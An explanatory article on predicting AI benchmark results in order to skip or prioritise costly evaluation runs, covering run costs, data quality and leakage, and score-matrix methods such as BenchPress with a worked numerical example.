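# Using predictive models to skip or prioritise AI evaluation runs

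## What it means to skip an evaluation, and what it saves

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves by giving it an input and applying a rule that turns its response into a result. Developers use evaluations to check whether a new version of a model improves on the old one, customers use them to compare products, and safety researchers use them to look for dangerous abilities. The more demanding tests cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per run, yet many of the results are predictable. For example, a model that beats its predecessor on five programming tests will probably beat it on a sixth. Researchers have therefore begun to train statistical models on past evaluation results and use the predictions to decide whether to run a new test in full, in part, later or not at all.

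Evaluators already skip some tests. In the leaderboard data that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses, only nine of 54 models have results on all nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods), and the paper attributes the gaps to expense. A predictive model adds an estimate of each missing result, and a good one also indicates how far to trust that estimate.

### What happens in an evaluation run

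An evaluation run uses a model, a scaffold, a set of tasks and a scorer to produce a score. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, the tasks are 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. A language model only produces text, so it works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold passes the problem report to the model. The model replies with a command, such as one that opens a file, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats, often for dozens of steps, until the model submits a change to the code. The scorer then runs the project's own tests, and the attempt succeeds only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. The score is the share of the 500 tasks that the model solves.

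An evaluation run is one execution of a test suite on one AI system under one fixed configuration. Changing an agent's scaffold makes it a different run, because an agent is a model and a scaffold together, and a test of an agent always measures both, as defined in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of agents' scores and costs, shows how much the scaffold can matter. Its page *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* covers an Anthropic model at a high reasoning setting. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web research, the model scored 68% in one scaffold for $562 and 25% in another for $1,474.

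An evaluation run leaves a record. It may hold only the score, or whether the agent succeeded at each task, or the full trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did and observed.

### Four things a team can skip

The smallest unit a team can skip is a single test item. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Each remaining task still costs the full amount to run.

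A team can also stop a run partway through. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent 45 steps on a bug in a path-handling function. The agent made its only change to the source code at step 23, which was correct, and then kept testing. Stopping at step 23 would have recorded the same result in about half the steps. The paper's system halts an attempt when the outcome looks settled.

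A team can also skip a whole benchmark, called the target benchmark, and predict its result from others that it does run, called probe benchmarks. *PACE* (2026) reports predicting scores on four agent benchmarks from selected items in cheaper benchmarks, with an average error below four points and for less than 1% of the full cost. Skipping a whole benchmark also saves the labour of setting it up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week before HAL. The drawback is that nobody observes the new system on the target benchmark, whereas running a reduced set of its items would still provide some fresh evidence.

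The last unit is the study that needs people, such as expert grading or a comparison with human performance. For example, the human baseline for RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from the evaluation organisation METR, comes from 71 attempts by experts, with a limit of eight hours per problem. Such studies are slow and expensive, which makes them tempting to skip, but there are few of them, so there is little data to train a predictor on.

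Skipping differs from postponing and reordering, although all three can start from the same prediction. A team that postpones a run still intends to make the measurement, perhaps before release or once a cheap test gives a reason to, and it loses time if the prediction is wrong. A team that reorders keeps every run but puts the most informative ones first. This saves nothing unless the early results let the team stop, for instance because a weak candidate drops out before the expensive tests begin. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes one such procedure for language-model tests, called Flash-HELM. Every model takes a cheap version of the test and only the top candidates take the detailed one, so for the lower-ranked models reordering becomes skipping.

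### What a run costs

Shi and colleagues took their cost figures in June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, which runs different models in the same scaffold on five software benchmarks. For three frontier models, one pass of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935. One pass of SWE-bench Multimodal, which covers the visible front end of applications, cost up to $2,270. (OpenHands uses a filtered version of that benchmark, but Shi and colleagues list 517 tasks beside the price, so dividing the price by 517 may give the wrong cost per task.) A model's cost on one benchmark is a poor guide to its cost on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified but the cheapest, at $64, on Commit0, where agents write software from scratch.

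Costs vary far more on HAL, which covers more scaffolds and much cheaper models. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models and nine benchmarks. On the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task sample of the larger benchmark, listed costs range from $4.16 to $1,599.90. Much of this variation comes from token prices. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text, and in September 2025 a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. More expensive runs did not reliably solve more tasks. The best agent on the page solved 72% of them for $464, and another solved none for $586.

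| Benchmark | What one pass contains | Cost of one pass | Compiled by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software problems | $715–935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | front-end software problems | $641–2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| Commit0 | 54 programs to write | $64–674 | Shi and colleagues |
| GAIA, one scaffold | 165 research questions | $122–1,305 | Shi and colleagues |
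| GAIA, all HAL configurations | 165 research questions | $7.80–2,829 | Hugging Face |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service cases | $0.31–180 | Hugging Face |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |

A typical HAL run costs much less than the upper ends of these ranges. Ndzomga calculated a median of $140 for GAIA and $163 for the 50-task SWE-bench sample, and about $800 to run one agent on all the HAL benchmarks in that study. HAL's costs are somewhat too high because they leave out providers' discounts for repeated text. They are also becoming outdated, because the HAL team has paused adding new models so that it can study reliability.

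Newer models are still expensive to evaluate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, paid about $4,800 to run its composite index on Claude Opus 4.7 at the highest setting and about $1,200 to run it on GPT-5.5 at a medium setting. The two models got the same score. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents try to speed up the software that serves language models, a complete evaluation of one new agent costs roughly $70 to $1,650.

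### Why the same tests run again and again

Few companies would mind paying a few hundred dollars for a single benchmark run, but the cost adds up for a team developing an agent, which tests after each change to the prompt, scaffold or model and also tests rival systems. Shi and colleagues say one development cycle may involve dozens of benchmark runs. Thirty runs of SWE-bench Verified at $760 each cost $22,800. If predictions make half of them unnecessary, the team saves $11,400, minus what it spends on probe benchmarks and on full runs to check the predictor.

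Training multiplies the runs further, because developers save snapshots of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and want to know how each one performs. The Pythia project released 2,464 checkpoints of its 16 research models. Hugging Face's article cites a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than training.

Evaluations are also repeated because an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. On HAL's 50-task sample, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold scored 54% and 68%, and cost about $913 and $1,790. A single run is therefore weak evidence of a small difference between two agents. Running the original HAL study eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

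Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and leave room for improvement, from regression tests, which an agent should pass nearly every time and which a team runs continuously to catch a decline. Regression tests are useful because of the rare run that contradicts the expected result, so skipping them because that result is almost always right could miss the declines they are meant to catch. A decline can occur even when the team has changed nothing, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice.

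A single agent benchmark can also take weeks if its tasks run one after another. HAL runs them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours, but the tokens cost the same.

### The vocabulary of prediction

Most of the predictions come from two kinds of statistical model. A *classifier* outputs a category or the probability of one. For example, given the first twenty steps of an attempt, it might output an 80% chance that the agent will solve the task. A *regression* outputs a number, such as an expected score of 62% on a fifth benchmark, given the scores on four others.

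Developers fit either kind of predictor to *training data*, then measure its errors on *test data* held out from the fitting. Shi and colleagues trained on the trajectories of all agents but one, tested on the remaining agent, and repeated this for each agent. The split matters because a predictor can reproduce the results in its training data and still fail to predict new ones.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 attempts a 90% chance of success, about 90 will succeed. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the predictor may replace a measurement. In one setting on SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues' system halted about 35% of attempts, so its coverage was about 35%. This saved only 26% of all steps, because the halted attempts had already run some of their steps.

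A *false skip* is a skipped run whose result would have changed a decision. Suppose a company releases any model that scores above 50%, and it skips a run because the predicted score is 62%. If the true score is 58%, the prediction is wrong but the decision to release is unaffected. If the true score is 48%, the skip is false because the company releases a model it would otherwise have held back. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a predictor was trained on and the cases it is used for, such as when someone trains it on agents in one scaffold and applies it to an agent in another.

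### Three purposes and the errors they tolerate

Whether an error of four points is acceptable depends on what the evaluation is for. A developer choosing between ten checkpoints needs their order, mostly near the top. If every predicted score is ten points too low, the developer still picks the right checkpoint. Ndzomga found that for agents, order is also easier to predict than scores. When the training data excluded all agents using one scaffold, the predicted scores became much less accurate, but the best selection method still put 90% of pairs in the right order. The other 10% are probably mostly close pairs, where a wrong choice matters little and the next round of testing can correct it.

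A published score has to be accurate because readers will compare it with scores that other people measured. On HAL's 50-task sample, three agents score 54%, three score 50% and three score 46%, so an error of four points, the upper limit that *PACE* reports for its average error, would move an agent past several competitors. But real measurements also vary, and HAL's page lists two for the same agent that differ by 14 points, so a predicted score may be no less accurate than a single run. It still needs to be labelled as a prediction, because readers would otherwise take it for independent evidence.

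Evaluations that rule out a danger leave the least room for error, and the testers who run them are short of time. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. If one model in a hundred has a certain dangerous ability, a predictor that always outputs "absent" is right 99% of the time but misses every dangerous model. Average accuracy is therefore close to useless here. Testers need to know the share of dangerous models the predictor would miss, but estimating it requires records of models that turned out to be dangerous, and very few exist.

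## The records and cheap features a predictor learns from

A predictor learns from records of past cases that include both the result and some information that was easier to obtain. The results are its *labels*, the answers it learns to reproduce, and the other information supplies its *features*, the inputs it works from. Wrong labels lead it to learn wrong answers, and badly chosen features can make it look accurate in testing but fail once a team relies on it.

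### Three levels of detail

Most published records are aggregate scores, such as 62% for one model on one benchmark. Together they form a score matrix, with models as rows, benchmarks as columns, and gaps where nobody ran the test or published the result. The matrix is enough to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, but it does not show which tasks the model failed. Two agents that both score 60% may have failed largely different tasks.

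Item-level records list the outcome of each task, which Ndzomga needed to identify tasks of medium difficulty. Transcripts also include the prompts, the model's outputs and, for an agent, the whole trajectory. Shi and colleagues needed these trajectories to train their early-stopping system.

HELM, a Stanford University project, puts many language models through the same tests and publishes the prompts and answers along with the scores. Most other results are scattered across papers, blog posts, leaderboards and log files in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format and a public repository that brings them together. The repository spans 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and by May 2026 it held more than 200,000 aggregate results. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they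 used and how to read the score. An optional second file holds item-level outcomes and transcripts, including an agent's tool calls. By a conservative estimate, repeating all the runs in the repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How a record becomes a wrong label

Two records of the same model on the same benchmark can show different scores because the testers used different settings. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The scores differ because the testers used different harnesses, the programs that put the questions to the model and mark its answers. Sometimes only the arithmetic differs. Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, is 5.47 when the program averages over tokens and 8.79 when it averages over words, although the model's total error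 on the text is the same.

Agents' recorded scores can also differ because of the scaffold. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports about 33% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. Subtracting a fixed amount per scaffold cannot correct for this, because a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. Batzner and colleagues found that switching between two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark from HAL, substantially raised accuracy with one version of Claude Opus and lowered it with another.

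A predictor could allow for such differences if the records included them, but most do not. In the *Every Eval Ever* repository, 98% of rows contain no usable information about the platform that served the model. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, appears in only 23% of rows on average across the 31 source formats.

Even a carefully kept record can contain results that have little to do with the model. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones item by item, which revealed reasons for differences that could not be seen in the aggregate scores. On one reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. On another test, the two runs used different examples because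 the order of rows in the underlying data had changed.

Developers also choose which of their own scores to publish. The announcements for the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 list 43 and 40 benchmark results, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), whose score matrix mixes such figures with third-party measurements. A developer can leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly, or report the reasoning effort that gives the best result. *Every Eval Ever* therefore records whether the model's developer or an independent party ran each test. Analysts can then compare the two kinds of score, but they still lack the results that developers didn't publish.

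Statisticians call such gaps *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. Suppose ten models have true scores of 41, 43, 45 and so on up to 59, and developers publish only the scores above 50. The published scores average 55 and the missing ones 45, so a predictor that fills each gap with the published average will be ten points too high on average. The usual check hides some of the published scores and measures how well the predictor recovers them. Its errors on those scores average out to zero, so the check doesn't detect the bias. Only running the missing evaluations would reveal it.

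Cost and popularity also create gaps. Many cells in HAL's data are empty because the runs were expensive, so the most expensive combinations of model and benchmark are likely to have the fewest records, even though skipping those runs would save the most. In *Every Eval Ever*, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. A predictor trained on it will have far fewer records to learn from for a small laboratory's first release than for GPT models.

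### When the benchmark itself is wrong

Some labels are wrong because the benchmark marks correct answers as failures. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises the audit on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which produces the opposite error, a pass that reflects memory more than skill.

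A predictor trained on these records may still forecast the next agent's SWE-bench Verified score quite well, because that agent will face the same flawed tests. It will be less reliable at predicting programming ability, and its forecasts will go wrong once somebody fixes the tests.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. The new version, presented in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scores from before and after the correction measure different things, but many tables will list them under one name.

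Analysts can reuse more of the old data when it is more detailed. They cannot convert an old aggregate score, but with item-level outcomes they can recalculate the score on the problems that did not change. With transcripts, they can also mark the stored answers against a corrected answer key without rerunning the model, provided the question stayed the same.

### What is known before, after a few tests, and during the run

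Features become available at different times, and the later ones generally cost more. Each can also cause *leakage*, which happens when a predictor gets information in testing that it will not have in real use. Leakage makes the measured error too small, so a team that trusts the measurement will skip runs it should have carried out.

| When available | Feature | Cost | How it can leak the answer |
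| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model is run | Release date | None | The training data include models released after the one being predicted |
| Before the model is run | Training compute | None if published, otherwise someone has to estimate it | The estimate may rest on the model's benchmark scores |
| Before the model is run | Model family | None | Almost identical versions of a model appear in both training and test data |
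| Before the model is run | Text description of the task | Some writing and one query to a language model | The language model has read the result, or the writer of the description knew it |
| After a few cheap tests | Scores on probe benchmarks | One run of each probe | The probe shares items with the target, or a summary score includes the target |
| After a few cheap tests | Rating from public votes | None to look up, but users must first vote on the model | Today's rating includes votes cast after the date of the prediction |
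| During the run | Steps, tool calls and errors so far | Everything spent up to that point | The feature uses the length or cost of the finished run |

The model family is the easiest of these to mishandle. Companies release many versions of one model, and their scores are often close. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test data, the predictor can do well by copying the first version's score, which it cannot do for the first model of a new family. Holding out one agent at a time does not solve this if the remaining agents include the same model in another scaffold. Duplicate records cause the same problem. *Every Eval Ever* gives each run its own identifier and leaves analysts to find duplicates, so a result that entered from both a paper and a leaderboard could appear in both the training and test data.

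Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, and it needs some adjustment before it becomes a useful feature. Developers often train a small model on more data than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Its raw compute then overstates its ability. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this with a formula from earlier research on how a model's prediction error *L* falls as the model and its training data grow:

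*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to earlier training runs. They calculate *L* for the actual model, find the values of *N* and *D* that reach the same *L* with the least compute, and use that amount of compute, about 6*ND* operations, as the feature. The calculation requires figures that the developers of most frontier models no longer publish.

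Probe scores, ratings and features taken from a trajectory in progress carry more information about the particular model. The two studies below test how accurate a predictor can be before anyone runs the target benchmark.

### Predicting a score from a description

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a language model can predict a benchmark score from a written description of the test. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers and converted them to a scale of 0 to 100. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, the data, the scoring method and the prompting, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. The predictor took this description and the name of the tested model as input and predicted the score.

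GPT-5 was the best predictor, with a mean absolute error of 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Conventional regressions on a numerical encoding of the text did little better than guessing the average, with errors of about 20 to 21 points. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions and were off by 19.6 points on average.

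An error of almost 15 points is too large for a prediction to replace a measurement in most decisions, and Park and colleagues do not propose that use. They consider the predictions more useful for ranking tests by difficulty. To check this, they compared pairs of results from the same paper, benchmark, model, metric and prompting method that differed only in the benchmark subset used. GPT-5 identified the harder subset far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points higher than that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, although their average errors differed by only about five points. Pairs with a larger true gap were easier to order, but the gap is unknown until the tests have been run.

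One example uses word puzzles from a radio programme. Callers have seconds to solve some of them live, and listeners have a week to solve the others. GPT-4o solved about 65% of the live puzzles and 6% of the weekly ones, and the predictions were 68% and 14%. Someone choosing which set to make into a benchmark would have learned from the predictions that the live puzzles leave current models less room to improve.

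Park and colleagues took precautions against leakage. They first let GPT-5 search the web, but an audit showed that the search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. With this tool the error fell only slightly, to 14.0 points. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from papers that appeared in September 2025, before search engines had indexed them. Its error on these was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, so memory of published results cannot explain most of its success.

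The descriptions may still leak the score, because the language model that wrote them was given it to identify which of a paper's results to describe. Park and colleagues checked 60 descriptions and found that none revealed the score, but it could still have influenced which difficulties the descriptions mention. The descriptions also draw on finished papers, whose authors already knew which parts had turned out hard. The description of the live radio puzzles, for example, calls them easier than the weekly challenges. A team describing a test that nobody has run would have less information, so its predictions would probably be somewhat worse.

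GPT-5 also gave confidence levels with its predictions. On the new papers, its error was 9.3 points for the 23 predictions with confidence above 50%. A team could use such predictions and run the evaluations for the rest, but 23 is a small sample, and an error above nine points would still reorder most leaderboards.

The study also gives little evidence about new models. It predicts how two well-known models will do on unfamiliar tests, but a team that wants to skip runs usually has a new model and familiar tests. A task description is the same for every model that takes the test, so a predictor cannot use it to tell two models apart.

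### Forecasting from dates, compute and ratings

Pimpale and colleagues instead used information about the model. They compared six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of frontier models, meaning the best models available at a given date or level of compute. Two of the methods predict the score directly from release date or training compute by fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and flattens as scores approach 100%.

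The other four methods first forecast a general measure of capability and then convert it into a benchmark score. In the first step, a straight line links the date or the compute to the capability measure, and in the second, an S-curve links that measure to the score:

capability = *c* × input + *d*

score = σ(*e* × capability + *f*)

Here σ is the S-curve, and *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* are numbers fitted to past models. One capability measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, PC-1, is a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. In an earlier study, PC-1 accounted for about 80% of that variation.

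For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six language benchmarks and split them into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error in score points, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
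| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method that started from the release date and went through PC-1 worked best, but the ranking is uncertain because only a few of the 38 models were at the frontier and some test periods covered just two months.

A separate backtest shows how much cheap tests can improve a prediction. Pimpale and colleagues predicted each model's score on a target benchmark from its actual PC-1, calculated from the other benchmarks so that the target score could not leak into the prediction. The error across all models was 6.8 points, less than half the 14.6 points from using the release date. Predictions from the actual Elo rating had an error of 8.0 points, and those from compute 10.2.

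They then forecast scores on agent benchmarks by predicting Elo from release date and scores from Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all frontier models. They made a low forecast from 17 models run in their own simple scaffold, and a high one that also included the best published results. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches the human experts, they forecast 0.73.

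On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast turned out somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for January. That gap is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. The low forecast was probably too low. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, had already matched it in one of two runs on HAL's 50-task sample and beaten it in the other, though the scaffold and tasks differ from those behind the forecast.

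OpenAI's audit makes the comparison harder to interpret. An agent that solved every problem except the roughly 82 with flawed tests would have scored about 84%, which is below the high forecast. An agent could score higher than that, because a flawed test may still accept some correct solutions and a model may remember the expected one. But the forecasters fitted a curve that levels off at 100%, and a forecast based on release dates and Elo ratings could not have accounted for test errors that nobody had yet found.

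This kind of forecast is also of limited use for deciding whether to skip or prioritise a single run. It estimates what the best model will score at a given time, so it gives the same estimate for a company's flagship and for a small, cheap model released on the same day.

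## Predicting a benchmark score from a model's other scores

A model's scores on other benchmarks can distinguish a flagship from a small model released on the same day. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, using these scores cut the error of a forecast from release date by more than half. A predictor can also fill in every empty cell of a score matrix, but its accuracy depends on how much the scores overlap.

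### Why scores are redundant

Models that do well on college chemistry questions usually do well on high-school chemistry too (an example from Smola's *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, 2026), and weak models tend to do badly at everything. Statisticians summarise this overlap with *factors*, hidden quantities that each affect many scores. They measure a factor's importance by the share of the variance, or differences between models' scores, that it explains. If general ability explains 90% of the variance on a set of tests, then knowing a model's general ability is enough to predict most of its results.

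Factor analysis comes from research on human intelligence. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied it to 29 models' results on HELM and identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The sample was small and the factors fitted it poorly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a fit index of 0.70 for that analysis, while social scientists usually require at least 0.90. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples. They thought the similarity of the tests had probably inflated their figure.

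In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) extracted a few capability factors from standard benchmarks and used them to predict other results. They assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they convert computing power into capability.

The number of factors needed depends on how varied the tests are. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one factor explains 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, though with only 19 models. Smola needed two factors to reach 90% on the 57 subjects of MMLU, but eight on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

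### The BenchPress score matrix

Ruan and colleagues' method needs scores on the same standard benchmarks for every model, which public records rarely include. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, by Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, describes BenchPress, a system that uses whatever scores a model already has to predict the rest.

To build their matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from the announcements of recent models, added every rival model mentioned there, and filled some gaps from leaderboards. The raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 7.6% of the cells. They kept one configuration per model and one version per benchmark to prevent leakage from near-duplicates. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of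 the cells.

The dataset's page, *benchpress score matrix*, warns that the scores come from many kinds of sources. Each row records the source and whether the tester used the benchmark's standard settings. The paper gives the share of scores that come from the models' own developers as about half in one passage and about four in five in another. Either way, the matrix reflects developers' selective reporting, which cannot be detected by hiding some of the published scores and predicting them.

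Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the matrix "effectively rank-2". In a rank-2 matrix, two numbers, called factors, describe each model and two describe each benchmark. Multiplying the matching factors and adding the products gives the score. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error. Two were also best on the transformed scores that BenchPress uses after they removed the 17 newest models from the training data, so the result does not depend on copying from closely related models.

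In blocks of the matrix without gaps, two factors explained 91% to 98% of the variance. These blocks are small. The one with the most models, 42, covers only four benchmarks, and the one with the most benchmarks, 13, covers only six models. Two factors may therefore be the best choice for filling this matrix even if models also differ in a third ability, which 2,604 scattered scores could be too few to estimate.

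The stronger factor is close to overall capability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, and it ranks the models in almost the same order as their average scores. The weaker factor separates long-document and coding tests from web-search and competition-mathematics tests. It ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, above GPT-5.5, from 2026, so it measures a kind of specialisation rather than overall capability.

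### How BenchPress fills a gap

BenchPress first applies the logit transform, which turns a percentage score *s* into log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). A rise from 50% to 60% becomes a step of 0.41, and a rise from 89% to 99% becomes a step of 2.50. The larger step is reasonable because a model that improves from 89% to 99% has eliminated ten of its eleven errors per hundred questions. The transform also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%.

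It then standardises each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. On every benchmark, 0 now means an average result and 1 a result one standard deviation above average. In these units, the prediction for one model on one benchmark is

prediction = *g* + *M* + *B* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

Here *g* is the average of all known scores, *M* is the amount by which the model's average exceeds *g*, and *B* is the amount by which the benchmark's average exceeds *g*. The numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ to the benchmark. Standardisation has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so *g* and *B* are zero. The formula therefore reduces to the model's average standardised score, *M*, plus a correction for the model's strengths and weaknesses.

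To find the *u*s and *v*s, BenchPress minimises

sum over known scores of (score − prediction)² + λ × (sum of all squared *u*s and *v*s)

with λ set to 0.1. The second part penalises large corrections, which a few unusual scores could otherwise produce. The procedure is called alternating least squares. It holds the *v*s fixed and solves for the *u*s, which is an ordinary regression for each model, then holds the *u*s fixed and solves for the *v*s, and repeats this until the values settle. BenchPress does it from ten random starting points, averages the results, and reverses the first two steps to return to percentages.

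A small matrix of invented scores shows the arithmetic. Models A to D have taken all three tests, but model E has not taken the coding test. Each cell gives the score followed by its standardised value.

| Model | Science | Maths | Coding | Average standardised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% (1) | 75% (1) | 50% (1) | 1 |
| B | 90% (1) | 25% (−1) | 50% (1) | 1/3 |
| C | 50% (−1) | 75% (1) | 10% (−1) | −1/3 |
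| D | 50% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−1) | −1 |
| E | 90% (1) | 50% (0) | ? | 1/2 |

The scores 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 are convenient because their logits are evenly spaced, so −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 can stand for them. In science, models A to D have the values 2, 2, 0 and 0. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1, which gives the standardised values 1, 1, −1 and −1. (BenchPress would include E's scores in the average. Leaving them out keeps the numbers round.)

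E's average is 0.5, so the model offset alone predicts 0.5 for coding. The coding column averages −1 on the logit scale, with a standard deviation of 1, so this prediction converts to a logit of −0.5, or 37%.

The correction uses what remains after subtracting each model's average. Nothing remains for A and D. B has remainders of 2/3, −4/3 and 2/3, and C has the same numbers with opposite signs. A single factor reproduces them exactly, with *v* equal to 1 for science, −2 for maths and 1 for coding, and *u* equal to 2/3 for B, −2/3 for C and 0 for the others. E's known remainders are 0.5 in science and −0.5 in maths. The *u* that fits them best is

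*u* = (0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2)) / (1² + 2²) = 1.5/5 = 0.3

The correction for coding is 0.3 × 1, which raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, or from 37% to 45%. A and B, which also scored 90% in science, both scored 50% in coding, so the correction moves E's predicted score most of the way towards theirs. With the penalty, the divisor would be 5.1 instead of 5, and the result would hardly change. BenchPress would then also adjust the *v*s to E's scores and fit a second factor.

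### Accuracy on hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 84 combinations of transform and prediction method by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the score matrix. BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.63 points. Some regressions were about as accurate but left at least 14% of the cells blank, because too few models had scores on both benchmarks the regression needed to compare.

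| Predictor | Median absolute error, points |
| --- | --- |
| Average score on the benchmark | 10.0 |
| The same, adjusted for the model's overall strength | 8.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method, using the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5, without names | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with names | 3.5 |

Similar errors in points can reflect very different amounts of skill. On a matrix built from HELM, BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing the benchmark's median score. On one built from *Every Eval Ever*, the errors were 2.89 and 7.00, so BenchPress improved on the guess by much more.

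GPT-5.5 received the target model's known scores and the results of the five models with the most similar profiles. Without names, it was about as accurate as BenchPress but cost more. Names may have helped because GPT-5.5 has information about what each benchmark tests, which would also be useful for a new model. It may also have memorised some published scores, which would not help with an untested model. Park and colleagues addressed this problem by predicting results reported in papers that had only just appeared. Zeng and Papailiopoulos made no such check, so the error of 3.5 points may be too low for an unreleased model.

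### Choosing the probe benchmarks

A team with a new model can choose which scores to measure first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for good first benchmarks, or probes, with a *greedy* search, which never reconsiders an earlier choice. They tried each benchmark alone, kept the one that gave the smallest error across the matrix, then tried each remaining benchmark as a second probe, and so on.

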